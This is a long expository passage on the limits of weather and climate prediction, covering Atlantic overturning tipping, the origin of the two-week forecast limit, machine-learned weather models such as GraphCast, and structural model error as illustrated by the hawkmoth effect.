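*The Snowball Earth transition in a climate model with drifting parameters* (2019) found the same kind of split in a global climate model. As a parameter drifted and then returned, an ensemble of runs separated into a warm climate and a freezing one. Without exact knowledge of the starting state, a forecaster can give only the probability of each climate.

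### The Atlantic overturning circulation

The most closely studied case for the coming centuries is the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, or AMOC. Warm, salty water flows north near the surface of the Atlantic, cools, sinks, and returns south at depth. The salt makes the northern water dense enough to sink. If rain or meltwater dilutes that water, the flow weakens and carries less salt north, which weakens it further.

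Henry Stommel put this feedback into a simple model in 1961, and it supplies the ocean in the five-variable model of de Melo Viríssimo and colleagues. A stripped-down version holds the temperature difference between north and south constant and needs only one variable, s, for the opposing effect of the salinity difference. In suitable units, the strength of the flow is 1 − s, and

s′ = F − |1 − s|s.

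Fresh water added at a rate F increases the salinity difference s, and flow in either direction reduces it by mixing the waters. A steady northward flow requires s(1 − s) = F. The left side is never more than 1/4, so the northward flow can persist only while F is at most 1/4. At that limit, its strength is still 0.5. With slightly more fresh water, the flow collapses and ends up running weakly the other way, at about −0.21. Reducing F a little does not restore the northward flow, because the reversed state exists for every positive F.

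Large models can behave in a similar way. According to *Constructing efficient score functions for rare event simulation in high-dimensional ocean-climate models* (2026), weak and strong overturning can coexist even in comprehensive models, but the probability that global warming triggers a collapse is poorly constrained. Statistical warning signs suggest that the AMOC has been losing stability in recent decades, but they can't give a reliable probability of collapse by a given date. In one 2023 ensemble, the circulation collapsed and stayed collapsed in two of ten runs, which suggests a probability of 20 percent. With so few runs, a standard 95 percent confidence interval extends from about 3 to 56 percent, and it covers only one model under one scenario. The paper's method concentrates computing on the rare runs in which the circulation collapses, because finding enough of them by ordinary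 simulation takes a great deal of computing.

Researchers also disagree about what is happening now and what comes next. *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse* (2025) cites one paper that calls the circulation the weakest in a millennium and another that attributes its changes since 1900 mainly to natural variability. One 2025 paper concludes from observations that future weakening will be limited, while another finds that the northern overturning shuts down after 2100 in climate-model projections. The last two could both be right, since a circulation that weakens only modestly this century might still shut down later.

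A common estimate is that the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC) would start to collapse at 4°C of global warming, with a range from 1.4 to 8°C. Van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026) argue in *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change* that such a threshold may not mean much, because stability depends on how fast the forcing changes. In their simulations, when the forcing rises slowly, the surface and the deep ocean adjust together, and more evaporation and less sea ice then help to counteract the feedbacks that weaken the flow. These adjustments take longer than the present rise in forcing allows. If the three researchers are right, fast warming could cause a collapse that slower warming to the same temperature would avoid.

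Tipping makes predictions of the second kind harder. As at the Lorenz model's threshold, the response to a small change can't be scaled up to predict the response to a large one. The outcome also depends on the path greenhouse gas concentrations take as well as their final level. If some members of an ensemble have a strong Atlantic circulation and others have hardly any, a single average would be misleading, so the forecast has to give the probability of each outcome and the statistics within it.

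That probability may depend on the present state of the ocean. Drótos and Bódai note that the probability has a unique value only if the ensemble started long enough before the split. They cite a 2025 finding by Deser and colleagues that AMOC variability takes up to about 40 years to develop fully. If a collapse could begin sooner than that, estimating its probability requires observations of today's ocean, as in a prediction of the first kind.

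## How far ahead the real atmosphere can be forecast

A forecast that starts from today's state is useful only while some trace of that state survives. In the ocean, a trace may last for decades. For the atmosphere, the usual estimate is two weeks, and people often credit Lorenz with it. In Popular Science's *New weather model may finally offer a reliable six-week forecast* (2026), Judah Cohen, a climatologist at MIT, says that Lorenz "came up with this theoretical two-week limit". The 1963 paper contains no such number, because its argument does not set a time scale. His three equations do have a time scale, but it is that of convection rolls in a thin layer of fluid, not storms.

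### Where two weeks came from

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) and *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* (Shen and colleagues, 2024) both trace the two-week limit to a 1966 report from the group of Jule Charney, who had questioned Lorenz in Tokyo. In the most realistic global model then available, small errors doubled in about five days. Charney's group extrapolated from this rate and put the limit at about two weeks.

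An error that doubles every five days grows about sevenfold in 14 days. A forecast therefore lasts two weeks if its starting error is one seventh of the error that would make it worthless. At the same rate, halving the starting error would add five days, and cutting it to a tenth would add nearly 17. With a constant doubling time, then, how far ahead a forecast can reach depends on the quality of the observations.

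Lorenz then looked for an estimate that did not depend on a model. In *Atmospheric predictability as revealed by naturally occurring analogues* (1969), he searched five years of Northern Hemisphere weather maps for days in different years that resembled each other. He treated one day of each pair as a slightly wrong version of the other and measured how quickly the two diverged afterward. He found many mediocre analogues but no good ones. The smallest differences took about eight days to double. Large errors grow more slowly than small ones, so he extrapolated to very small errors and got a doubling time of about 2.5 days. That figure depends heavily on the extrapolation, because he had no pairs close enough to check it.

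A longer record would hardly have helped. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that forecasting from past records in this way would take about 10³⁰ years of data.

Estimates of the error doubling time have fallen, from five days in Charney's report to three in Lorenz's 1972 talk and about one day in Vonich and Hakim's account of current physics-based models. This is probably because newer models include smaller motions, which change faster. If so, the atmosphere has no single doubling time, and how fast an error grows depends on its size in kilometres as well as its strength.

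### A limit that better observations cannot move

Lorenz worked out the consequences in another 1969 paper, *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*. A cumulus cloud can form and disappear within an hour, while a storm system lasts for days. An error in the position of a few clouds soon makes the forecast wrong for all motions of that size. The errors then spread to motions about twice as large, where the forecast takes longer to go wrong, and so on up to the largest weather patterns.

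His model divided atmospheric motions into 21 size ranges, each half the size of the one before, from the circumference of the Earth down to about 40 metres. One equation for each range described how the error there grew. He estimated the coefficients from the atmosphere's kinetic energy at each size. With these values, the limit of forecasting was about an hour for cumulus clouds, a few days for storm systems, and slightly over two weeks for the largest patterns.

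A simpler calculation shows why such a limit can exist. An eddy of size ℓ moving at speed u has a turnover time of roughly ℓ/u, the time it takes to go around once. As *Predictability in Rotating Turbulence* (2022) presents Lorenz's argument, an error spreads to an eddy from eddies half its size in about one turnover time of the larger eddy.

In ordinary three-dimensional turbulence, u is proportional to the cube root of ℓ, so the turnover time is proportional to ℓ^(2/3). Halving the size multiplies it by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63. If the largest eddies have a turnover time τ₀, an error that starts in infinitely small eddies reaches them after

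T = τ₀(1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + 0.63³ + …) = τ₀/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7τ₀.

The sum has infinitely many terms but a finite total. In two-dimensional turbulence, by contrast, small eddies turn over no faster than large ones, so every term equals τ₀ and the total is infinite. Here are both cases for a turnover time of five days in the largest eddies:

| Size of the eddies where the error starts (largest = 1) | Days until the largest eddies are wrong, if small eddies turn over faster | Days, if all eddies turn over equally fast |
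|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 1/4 | 8.1 | 10 |
| 1/8 | 10.1 | 15 |
| 1/32 | 12.2 | 25 |
| 1/1,024 | 13.4 | 50 |
| 1/1,048,576 | 13.5 | 100 |

In the middle column, observing eddies a thousand times smaller than 1/1,024 extends the forecast by only about three hours. No improvement can take it past 13.5 days, a finite-time limit that some authors call the "real butterfly effect".

The Lorenz model has no such limit, because each thousandfold gain in accuracy adds the same 7.6 time units to a forecast. Hassanzadeh and colleagues explain that the 1963 equations lack the real butterfly effect because they have no smaller scales for errors to come from. Lorenz's argument from near-returns in the 1963 paper depends on the assumption that two states will still be close after any fixed time if they start close enough together. That assumption would fail if eddies could be infinitely small.

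Viscosity smooths out motions smaller than about a millimetre, so real eddies can't be infinitely small. Below that size, more accurate observations would again add a fixed amount of time to the forecast, but only seconds or minutes.

Whether the atmosphere is like the middle column or the right-hand one depends on how its kinetic energy is divided among eddies of different sizes. If the energy falls off more slowly than the cube of the wavenumber (the number of waves that fit into a given distance), smaller eddies turn over faster and the sum is finite. Aircraft measurements show that it falls off at about the cube for patterns larger than several hundred kilometres, but much more slowly for smaller ones. The case for a finite-time limit therefore depends on the smaller motions, which weather models have the most trouble representing.

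The total of 2.7τ₀ is only a rough estimate because it depends on how the eddy sizes are divided into steps. The sum is finite when each step halves the size. If every whole number of waves had its own step, each taking a full turnover time, the terms would be 1, 0.63, 0.48, 0.40 and so on, and their sum would grow without limit. Halving is more reasonable physically, since an error hardly needs a full turnover to spread to eddies of almost the same size.

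The 1969 model has more serious faults. According to Vonich and Hakim, Shen and his colleagues have argued in several papers that it illustrates error growth well but cannot be used to measure the atmosphere's limit, because it leaves out dissipation and baroclinic processes, by which storms outside the tropics draw energy from the temperature contrast between warm and cold air. Lorenz accepted this criticism in 1996. The equations are also linear, so nothing in them stops an error from growing forever, and Lorenz had to impose a ceiling at each scale. The model is a good reason to take a finite-time limit seriously, but it is weak evidence for its figure of slightly over two weeks.

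### What detailed physical models give

Researchers still estimate the limit with twin experiments, which compare pairs of simulations that start almost alike. Some recent models have grids fine enough to simulate thunderstorms directly, so tiny errors can begin where Lorenz thought they would. Vonich and Hakim summarise results from Falko Judt (2018 and 2020) and Tobias Selz (2019), in which the errors stopped growing after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics.

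Fuqing Zhang and colleagues (2019) started from today's forecasts, using the European Centre's model with a 9-kilometre grid and an American model with a 3-kilometre grid. They found that forecasts of day-to-day weather in the middle latitudes were useful for about ten days, and that reducing starting errors to a tenth of their size would extend this to about 15. Penn State, where Zhang worked, announced that new technology could add four or five days over the coming decades.

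A gain of five days from a tenfold improvement does not prove that a finite-time limit exists, because errors that grow exponentially with a doubling time of 1.5 days would give the same gain for every tenfold improvement. If there is a finite-time limit, later improvements must add less and less.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues compared sets of runs with smaller and smaller starting differences in two physics-based models: ICON, a German weather model, and PlaSim, the climate model that Tél and colleagues used. The smallest differences grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two, so making them smaller gained little forecast time. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) describes the sequence that earlier simulations revealed. A weak disturbance first grows rapidly in convection, which includes showers and thunderstorms. Gravity waves, which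 are buoyancy-driven ripples in the air, carry it outward. The large-scale winds and pressure then adjust to it, and it keeps growing in storm systems.

A twin experiment assumes a perfect model, so it measures how predictable the model is. If a model exaggerates how strongly thunderstorms affect the wider flow, its limit will be too short. Still, several detailed models give limits of roughly two to three weeks, and their agreement is much better evidence than either the 1966 extrapolation or the 1969 equations.

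The figure also depends on what counts as a forecast. Averaging an ensemble of forecasts removes much of the random error. Roberto Buizza and Martin Leutbecher found in 2015 that ensemble forecasts had some skill up to about 23 days ahead.

### Hindcasts that follow the weather for a month

The most direct challenge to the two-week figure comes from GraphCast, a neural network developed by Google DeepMind. DeepMind trained it on ERA5, the European Centre's reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physical model. GraphCast takes the weather at two times six hours apart and calculates the weather six hours after the second. It extends the forecast by repeating this step with its own output as the new input.

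Vonich and Hakim used a version of GraphCast with a one-degree grid, about 110 kilometres at the equator, trained on data from 1979 to 2015. They made 732 hindcasts, or forecasts of past weather, starting at midnight and noon on every day of 2020. For each one, they searched for a slightly different starting state that would have produced a better forecast.

The search required a known outcome, which ERA5 provided. Vonich and Hakim ran a forecast, compared it with ERA5 at every step, and worked backwards through the network to find how each starting value had affected the total error. They then adjusted the starting state slightly and ran the forecast again, up to 100 times for each forecast length. Lea and colleagues had applied the same technique, the adjoint method, to long runs of the Lorenz model, and it failed. Vonich and Hakim had a similar difficulty with forecasts longer than about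 five days, so they began with the first two days and added three days at a time.

At day 10, the average squared error was 86 percent lower than in ordinary GraphCast forecasts, which makes the typical error about 63 percent smaller. The squared error fell by at least 77 percent in every case.

These searches covered 14 days, but for 61 of the dates Vonich and Hakim extended them to 32 days. The resulting hindcasts were as accurate at day 15 as ordinary forecasts are at day 5. They measured the anomaly correlation, which compares the predicted and actual departures from normal for the time of year. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship, and forecasters usually call a forecast useful while it stays above 0.6. For the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface, the correlation stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days, and some skill was statistically detectable until day 33.

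Vonich and Hakim call this an existence proof because, for each date, some starting state let GraphCast follow the real large-scale weather for far longer than two weeks. The changes to the starting states were about as large as the usual errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state, so the better ones were not wildly unrealistic. Vonich and Hakim argue that if rapid error growth at small scales imposed a two-week limit, no starting state should have worked for a month. They think the natural explanation is that the atmosphere is at least this predictable at large scales.

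That conclusion does not follow, because they chose the starting states after the fact. The two-line rule for successive peaks shows the problem. If someone tosses a coin 30 times, there is some starting value between 0 and 1 from which the rule produces a sequence that is above one half for every head and below it for every tail. Anyone who knows the results can find such a value by adjusting it to about one part in a billion. The rule would then "forecast" all 30 tosses correctly, although coin tosses are not predictable.

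GraphCast is sensitive enough for something similar to happen. In Vonich and Hakim's twin experiment, its errors doubled about once a day, so a tiny change could grow about a billionfold in 30 days. A minute change to the starting state could therefore reproduce the effect of a disturbance, perhaps from a cluster of thunderstorms, that reached the real atmosphere's large-scale flow in the second week. The numerical precision their searches needed fits this explanation. With numbers stored to about seven digits, searches beyond 14 days brought little benefit because the adjustments had to be so fine. The 32-day searches used about sixteen digits, far more than any weather observation can provide.

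The coin example exaggerates the freedom the researchers had, since GraphCast cannot reproduce every possible sequence of weather maps. Its starting state contained only about 1.6 percent as many numbers as the 32 days of weather it had to match. The result shows that GraphCast can produce sequences very close to the real weather for about a month. This is impressive for a model that was not trained on data from that year, and it resembles the shadowing that Wang and colleagues used to find nearby trajectories of the Lorenz model. But it does not show that anyone could have picked the right starting state in advance.

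If the improved starting states are closer to the true state of the atmosphere, they should also help other models. Vonich and Hakim tried them in Pangu-Weather, a neural network from Huawei. The squared error fell by at most 21 percent, at day 4, compared with 62 percent for GraphCast on the same day, and some Pangu-Weather forecasts got worse. In an earlier study of the 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest, they had found similar gains in both models, which suggested that errors in GraphCast mattered little. The larger sample in the newer study indicates that many of the adjustments compensate for GraphCast's errors.

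The test was somewhat unfair to Pangu-Weather, which uses a finer grid and can take only one of the two starting times, so 21 percent may understate how much the adjustments corrected real errors. Balloon measurements also suggest that some adjustments did so. They indicate that ERA5 makes the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, too weak, and the adjustments strengthened it on average. A forecaster could apply that average correction in advance, but it lowered the error by only 1 to 2 percent over 30 days. Nearly all the gain came from adjustments specific to each date, which required knowing the weather that followed.

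Vonich and Hakim considered whether they had only found a way to trick the network, much as tiny changes to a picture can make an image classifier mislabel it. They think this unlikely, partly because the average adjustments make physical sense and partly because running the search ten times as long hardly improved the result. These are reasonable answers, but the adjustments still depend on hindsight. A better test would work out the adjustments using only weather observed before the forecast begins, then measure how long the forecast stays accurate. Vonich and Hakim say that nobody yet knows how to find such starting states in real time.

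### Learned models without the fast errors

Another reason not to use GraphCast to measure the atmosphere's predictability limit is that very small errors grow much more slowly in models that learn from past weather than in detailed physical models. Selz and George Craig first found this in 2023 with Pangu-Weather. When they made the starting differences smaller, the growth rate stayed about the same, as it does in the Lorenz model. Vonich and Hakim report the same behaviour in GraphCast.

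When starting errors are as large as those in today's observations, learned and physical models behave much alike. The error growth missing from learned models therefore makes little difference to an ordinary forecast, but it matters a great deal for estimating how far ahead we could forecast with perfect observations.

Vonich and Hakim suggest that the learned models may be right, and that small-scale errors may affect the large-scale flow only weakly. Hassanzadeh and colleagues offer another explanation, coarse-graining, in which the training data leave out the small, fast motions. ERA5 comes from a model with a grid of about 31 kilometres, and many networks learn only from states 6 or 24 hours apart. Such a network can learn the average effect of thunderstorms on the wider flow without representing any individual storm whose position could be wrong.

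They tested this on a system that Lorenz introduced in 1996, in which 8 large, slow variables interact with 256 small, fast ones. Its equations are known, so the true error growth is too. They trained networks of the same design on different selections of the data. A network trained on only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them well, but its errors grew about eight times more slowly than in the system itself. A network trained on every variable at every time step reproduced the rapid error growth, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than the first network's.

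This is strong evidence against using a learned model to infer how far ahead the atmosphere can be forecast. The first network forecast well but gave a completely wrong impression of how fast errors grow in the system it had learned from. GraphCast could be equally misleading about the atmosphere.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained networks to predict the past and found another sign that learned models are missing something. Friction and heat conduction smooth out small differences, so a physical calculation run backwards has to recreate them, and its errors grow extremely fast. Yet a network trained on ERA5 predicted earlier weather with useful skill up to 6.5 days back, compared with 9.1 days ahead for the same kind of network running forwards. In the 1996 system, this ability disappeared when the network was trained on all the variables at every time step.

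They then looked for the same trade-off in a leading weather model. Pangu-Weather has four separate networks, which advance the forecast by 1, 3, 6 or 24 hours at a time. With the 24-hour network, forecasts were useful for 9.3 days, and small errors grew slowly. With the 1-hour network, small errors grew rapidly and spread to larger scales, much as in ICON, but forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days.

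This comparison is less convincing than the one with the 1996 system, because the networks also differ in how often they run. To forecast two days ahead, the 1-hour network runs 48 times and the 24-hour network only twice, and each run adds its own error. Some of the lost skill may come from this build-up rather than from representing faster motions. Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim that the 1-hour network shows the real butterfly effect. It generates too much variation at the smallest scales, and its errors do not always grow fastest where it is raining, whereas those in physical models do.

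Many newer learned models are designed to produce ensembles with a realistic spread among their runs. Chen and colleagues compared four of them with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble, using 50 runs of each over five days. Three of the four, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and AIFS-ENS, learn everything from data. The fourth, NeuralGCM-ENS, calculates the large-scale flow from physical equations and uses a neural network for the rest.

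In all four, the differences between runs spread to larger scales over time, as they should. For patterns about 4,000 kilometres across, the spread soon matched that of the physics-based ensemble. At about 400 kilometres, NeuralGCM-ENS started with less than a tenth of the expected spread and never showed the rapid growth that should have made up the shortfall.

Chen and colleagues conclude that learned models in general struggle to reproduce this early growth, but their evidence is weak. The other three models began close to their maximum spread at 400 kilometres, so rapid growth could not appear. All the forecasts also started on the same date, 26 June 2021, which they chose because there were many thunderstorms over North America. The finding agrees with the earlier work on Pangu-Weather, but it adds only one clear case.

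A missing process does not prove that the physical models have the limit right. Hassanzadeh and colleagues point out that almost everything scientists believe about how tiny errors grow comes from numerical models that have their own faults. But two to three weeks is still the best-supported estimate for day-to-day weather for now, because the models behind it at least include the motions that could impose a limit.

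### Replacing the atmosphere's energy

Wei Zhang and Zoltan Toth avoid error growth in *A New Approach to Estimating the Limit of Predictability* (2026). They begin with an atmosphere that exchanges nothing with its surroundings and whose state is perfectly known. Exact laws would preserve all the information in that state, so a forecast could extend indefinitely far ahead.

The real atmosphere absorbs sunlight, which has random quantum properties that nobody can know in advance. According to Zhang and Toth, this noise first destroys information at the smallest scales, and the movement of energy to larger scales then spreads the noise through the whole atmosphere. Once new energy has replaced all the original energy, no information about the starting state remains. They calculate how long this takes from the atmosphere's total energy and the radiation flowing in and out at the top, both of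 which scientists know fairly well.

A rough calculation gives a result similar to Zhang and Toth's figure of 129 days, give or take seven. The air above each square metre has a mass of about 10,000 kilograms and an average temperature of about 250 kelvin, so its heat and gravitational energy together come to about 2.5 billion joules. The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, and at that rate replacing the energy would take about 120 days.

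Press accounts disagree about whether skilful forecasts could reach 129 days. Physics World's *How far ahead can we predict the weather?* quotes Toth as saying that they could extend from 14 days to 129 at most. iXBT Live's *Точный прогноз погоды на 71 день станет реальностью* (2026) announces in its headline that accurate 71-day forecasts will become a reality. According to Techno-Science's *La limite de prédiction météorologique serait de... 129 jours* (2026), every usable trace of the starting state would be gone after 129 days, but useful forecasts could gain only about 57 days at most.

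The paper's abstract supports Techno-Science's account. Zhang and Toth add at most 57 days to today's 14 days of skilful forecasts, for a total of about 71. For another 57 days, forecasts would have slightly less skill than anyone can detect today. These periods add up to the full 129 days, apart from rounding. The 71 and 129 days are both upper limits, so iXBT Live's "will become a reality" is an overstatement.

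The estimate assumes that the limit of predictability equals the time it takes to replace the energy. Toth told Physics World that this idea "came to us intuitively". He had a fair reason for wanting a new method, since earlier studies had to make assumptions about errors too small to observe or model. But replacing energy need not erase information. A pendulum clock loses its swing energy to friction within hours, and a falling weight replaces it, yet the position of the hands is predictable for weeks. Similarly, the winds high above the equator reverse direction roughly every 14 months, and forecasters can usually predict that cycle well beyond 129 days.

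Information about the atmosphere's starting state can also disappear long before sunlight replaces the atmosphere's energy. In the twin experiments, a tiny disturbance ruined the forecast within about three weeks, by which time sunlight would have replaced only about a sixth of that energy. The quantum noise in sunlight is a tiny disturbance too, so it should grow in the same way. A skilful 71-day forecast of daily weather would therefore be possible only if very small errors grew much more slowly in the real atmosphere than they do in detailed physical models.

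## When the model itself is wrong

Twin experiments assume a perfect model, but the real atmosphere does not exactly follow any model's equations. Wrong equations and a wrong starting state both make a forecast drift away from the truth. Almost every starting state of the Lorenz model leads to the same long-run statistics, which are the model's climate, so an error in the starting state has almost no effect on them over a long run. Wrong equations can make these statistics wrong however long the run.

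### A small error in the heating

Suppose the true heating parameter is r = 28, and a forecaster who knows the present state exactly runs the model with r = 28.1. If X is 8, the extra heating changes Y by 0.8 per time unit, so after a tenth of a time unit Y is wrong by about 0.08. This error then grows like any other, and at the average rate of 0.906 it takes about 5.5 time units, or seven circuits, to reach 11.2, the typical difference between two unrelated values of X. The wrong heating also keeps adding new errors, so the forecast probably fails a little sooner. Estimating r a hundred times more accurately would extend the forecast by only about five time units.

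The effect on the long-run average is much smaller. Lea and colleagues measured a slope of 0.96, so mean Z rises from 23.55 to about 23.65, an error of 0.4 percent. A longer run would neither remove nor increase this error.

### Errors that tuning cannot remove

A forecaster with enough observations could correct a wrong value of r. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace’s Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, distinguish this kind of mistake from structural error, where the equations have the wrong form and no choice of parameters makes them right. The Lorenz model has a structural error as a description of convection. At r = 30 the model is chaotic, but the fluid that Park and colleagues simulated settled into steady rolls. The model's climate at that value is qualitatively wrong because it includes reversals that the fluid never makes.

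That error is large, since the model leaves out nearly all the fluid's waves. A tiny structural error can also spoil the statistics, as a change to the two-line rule for successive peaks shows. Suppose the true system follows that rule, except that any result above 1023/1024 becomes 1023/1024. The two rules never differ by more than 0.001 in one step, and they differ at all for only about one value in a thousand.

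Eventually, though, almost every sequence reaches one of those values, and the true rule then gives 1023/1024. The next value is 1/512, and the values then double until they reach 1/2, which leads back to 1023/1024. The true system therefore repeats the same ten values forever, with an average of 0.20. The ordinary two-line rule, used as a model, would predict values that never repeat and average 0.50. The model would still predict the right frequency of storms, since one value in ten is above 0.9 in both cases, but the real storms would come at regular intervals.

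### The demon's apprentices

Frigg and colleagues argue that even the slightest structural error can compromise a nonlinear model's probability forecasts. Erica Thompson named this the hawkmoth effect, by analogy with the butterfly effect. Frigg and colleagues illustrate it with a story about Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the world's exact state and laws and can calculate everything that follows. The demon's two apprentices forecast the number of fish in a pond. Both calculate perfectly but know the present number only roughly. The senior apprentice knows the true rule for how the population changes, but the freshman's rule is slightly wrong.

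Let ρ be the density of fish as a share of the most the pond can hold. The freshman calculates next week's value with the logistic map:

L = 4ρ(1 − ρ)

Frigg and colleagues write the true rule as a fourth-degree polynomial, which simplifies to

L − L(1 − L)/50.

The two results never differ by more than 0.005. But the logistic map is the two-line rule with a change of variable (if M follows the two-line rule, sin²(πM/2) follows the logistic map), so small errors double each week on average. At that rate, an error of 0.005 grows to 0.64 in seven weeks.

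Frigg and colleagues gave both apprentices the same 1,024 starting values, all close to the true one, and sorted the results into 32 equal bins. The two forecasts overlapped fairly well after two and four weeks. After eight weeks they hardly overlapped, so the freshman was giving high probabilities to outcomes that would not happen and almost none to those that would.

To check that this was not bad luck, they repeated the experiment from 2,048 randomly chosen starting points. They measured the disagreement by the relative entropy,

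S = Σ p ln(p/q),

where p is the freshman's probability for a bin and q is the senior's. It is zero when the forecasts are identical and could not exceed about 10.4 in this experiment. The first example had scored 8.23. At eight weeks, the apprentices agreed in only about a quarter of the cases, and almost half the cases scored 7 or more.

Smaller disagreements can also be costly. Later in the story, the freshman opens a casino that takes bets on the population four weeks ahead, when his forecasts still look good, and sets the odds from his own probabilities. Nine gamblers start with £1,000 each, and every round each bets a tenth of their money on outcomes within a certain range of odds. They know nothing that the casino doesn't. After 2,500 rounds, seven of them have at least ten times their original money. When Frigg and colleagues gave the casino £1 million and tried all 2,048 starting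 points, most of the casinos failed within a few rounds, and none lasted beyond 40. The freshman could stay in business by never paying a winner more than five times the stake, including the stake itself, which means treating every outcome as if it had at least a 20 percent chance.

The freshman's forecasts fail because his ensemble represents only his uncertainty about the starting state. His starting values were so close together that eight weeks of error growth had not spread the forecasts over the whole range, and the wrong rule had made them all wrong. Averaging over many possible rules would be one remedy, but Frigg and colleagues argue that nobody can list all the possible models of a system or assign them probabilities that aren't arbitrary.

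By weeks 16 and 32, however, the two forecasts looked similar again, and both resembled the long-run distribution of the logistic map, so the freshman had the pond's climate roughly right. Frigg and colleagues warn against relying on this for two reasons. The first is that similar rules need not have similar long-run distributions. The capped two-line rule shows that this is true, but its importance for climate projection depends on how common such cases are. The second is that the real climate is changing and has no fixed distribution to approach. This is less serious than it seems, because an ensemble that follows one history of forcing has a definite distribution at every date.

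### How common is the problem?

Frigg and colleagues think the problem is probably general, citing a mathematical property called structural stability. A system is structurally stable if every sufficiently small change to its equations leaves the whole pattern of its trajectories the same, apart from a slight continuous distortion. Structural stability is not the rule in systems with many variables. They conclude that anyone who makes predictions with a nonlinear model should first show that the model is structurally stable. They admit that their step from instability to misleading probabilities is a plausibility argument, not a proof.

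Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, reply that a lack of structural stability implies much less than this. A single nearby system with a different pattern is enough to make a system structurally unstable, even if all the others behave almost identically. Structural stability also concerns the shape of the pattern, not distances, so a lack of it does not show how large any error will be. They give the solar system as an example of a structurally unstable system that astronomers predict very well. The usual definition also requires each state to have only one possible predecessor, so it does not apply to the logistic map, where 0.3 and 0.7 both lead to 0.84.

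The Lorenz model supports their reply. Frigg and colleagues cite a theorem that a structurally stable system must be uniformly hyperbolic. The Lorenz model is not uniformly hyperbolic, so it is structurally unstable, yet changing r from 28 to 28.1 moves mean Z by only about 0.1.

Nabergall and colleagues are less convincing when they call the fish example atypical. They argue that the two rules are not close because their difference, though small between 0 and 1, becomes huge outside that range. But the population never leaves that range, and within it even the slopes of the two rules differ by at most 0.08, compared with slopes of up to 4 in the logistic map itself. The example's effect on forecasts is not unusual either, since an ordinary error of 0.1 in r has much the same effect on a forecast of the Lorenz model. After a few time units, a narrow ensemble run with that error would assign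 high probability to the wrong states.

Nabergall and colleagues also concede that model errors can matter more in practice than errors in the starting conditions. Seven to ten days before Hurricane Sandy reached New York in 2012, the European Centre's ensemble correctly predicted landfall there, while the main American ensemble predicted that the storm would head out to sea. Some climate models predict a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation under global warming, and others with similar treatments of ocean mixing do not. Nabergall and colleagues conclude that researchers have to examine such cases one at a time, because no general theorem shows which models to distrust. *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths* (Frigg and Smith, 2022) rejects the criticisms and maintains that structural error limits probability forecasts in principle when a model is structurally unstable.

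Frigg and colleagues are right that a small error in the equations can make narrow probabilities badly misleading in a forecast for a particular date. They have not shown that small errors usually spoil long-run statistics. Even the capped two-line rule is a special case. If the cap is 0.999 instead of 1023/1024 (about 0.99902), the true system settles into a cycle of 50 values whose average is 0.500, the same as the model's.

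For climate projection, the warning therefore applies most strongly to very detailed claims. Frigg and colleagues criticise the British projections UKCP09, which gave probabilities for the temperature on the hottest day in central London in 2080. A projection of the global average is less sensitive to small errors, and scientists can test it against observations. Frigg and colleagues say that their argument casts no doubt on human-caused climate change, which both basic physics and observations support.

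### How past projections turned out

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020) compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with the warming that followed. Ten were consistent with observations. Some of the others had assumed the wrong amounts of greenhouse gases, which is a mistake about human behaviour rather than the climate's response. James Hansen's 1988 projection, for example, warmed too fast largely because it assumed more methane and chlorofluorocarbons than the air came to contain. When the comparison used warming per unit of forcing instead, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

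The second comparison is the better test of a prediction of the second kind. It gives good evidence that structural errors did not ruin these projections, some of which came from very simple models. But it tests only one global number, over a few decades and about a degree of warming. A model could pass and still get regional rainfall badly wrong, or have errors that matter only at higher temperatures.

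### Why clouds keep the estimates apart

The largest disagreements between climate models come from sizeable errors whose causes are understood. Quanta Magazine's *Climate Physicists Face the Ghosts in Their Machines* (2026) describes clouds as the factor that makes it especially hard to tell how hot the planet will get. A climate model with grid cells 100 kilometres wide cannot simulate individual clouds, so it estimates their combined effect from the average temperature, moisture and wind in each cell. Models differ in how they make this estimate.

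A small error in how a model represents clouds can greatly change the warming it predicts. Doubling atmospheric CO2 initially reduces the heat escaping to space by about 3.9 watts per square metre, and the planet warms until it has made up the difference. If each degree of warming increases the net heat loss by 1.3 watts per square metre, the planet has to warm by 3°C. If clouds reflect less sunlight as the planet warms, so that the net loss increases by only 0.8 watts per degree, the warming is 4.9°C. If clouds instead raise the figure to 1.8 watts, the warming is 2.2°C. The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, so a model has to get a very small part of the energy budget right.

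The climate models available for the IPCC's 2021 assessment gave between 1.8 and 5.6°C of long-term warming for doubled CO2. The IPCC added evidence from observations and past climates to narrow this to a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C, with a best estimate of 3°C. The spread among the models, like the similar range from the 1990s, comes mainly from differences between their equations, not from chaos.

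Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, explain that clouds respond both to warming and, separately, to greenhouse gases, which alter how clouds gain and lose heat by radiation. Temperatures and greenhouse gases have risen together, so observations do not clearly show how much each has affected clouds. A model that confuses the two effects could match the past and still be wrong about a future in which temperatures and greenhouse gases change separately, for instance if people cooled the planet artificially while CO2 stayed high.

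### Learning an attractor from data

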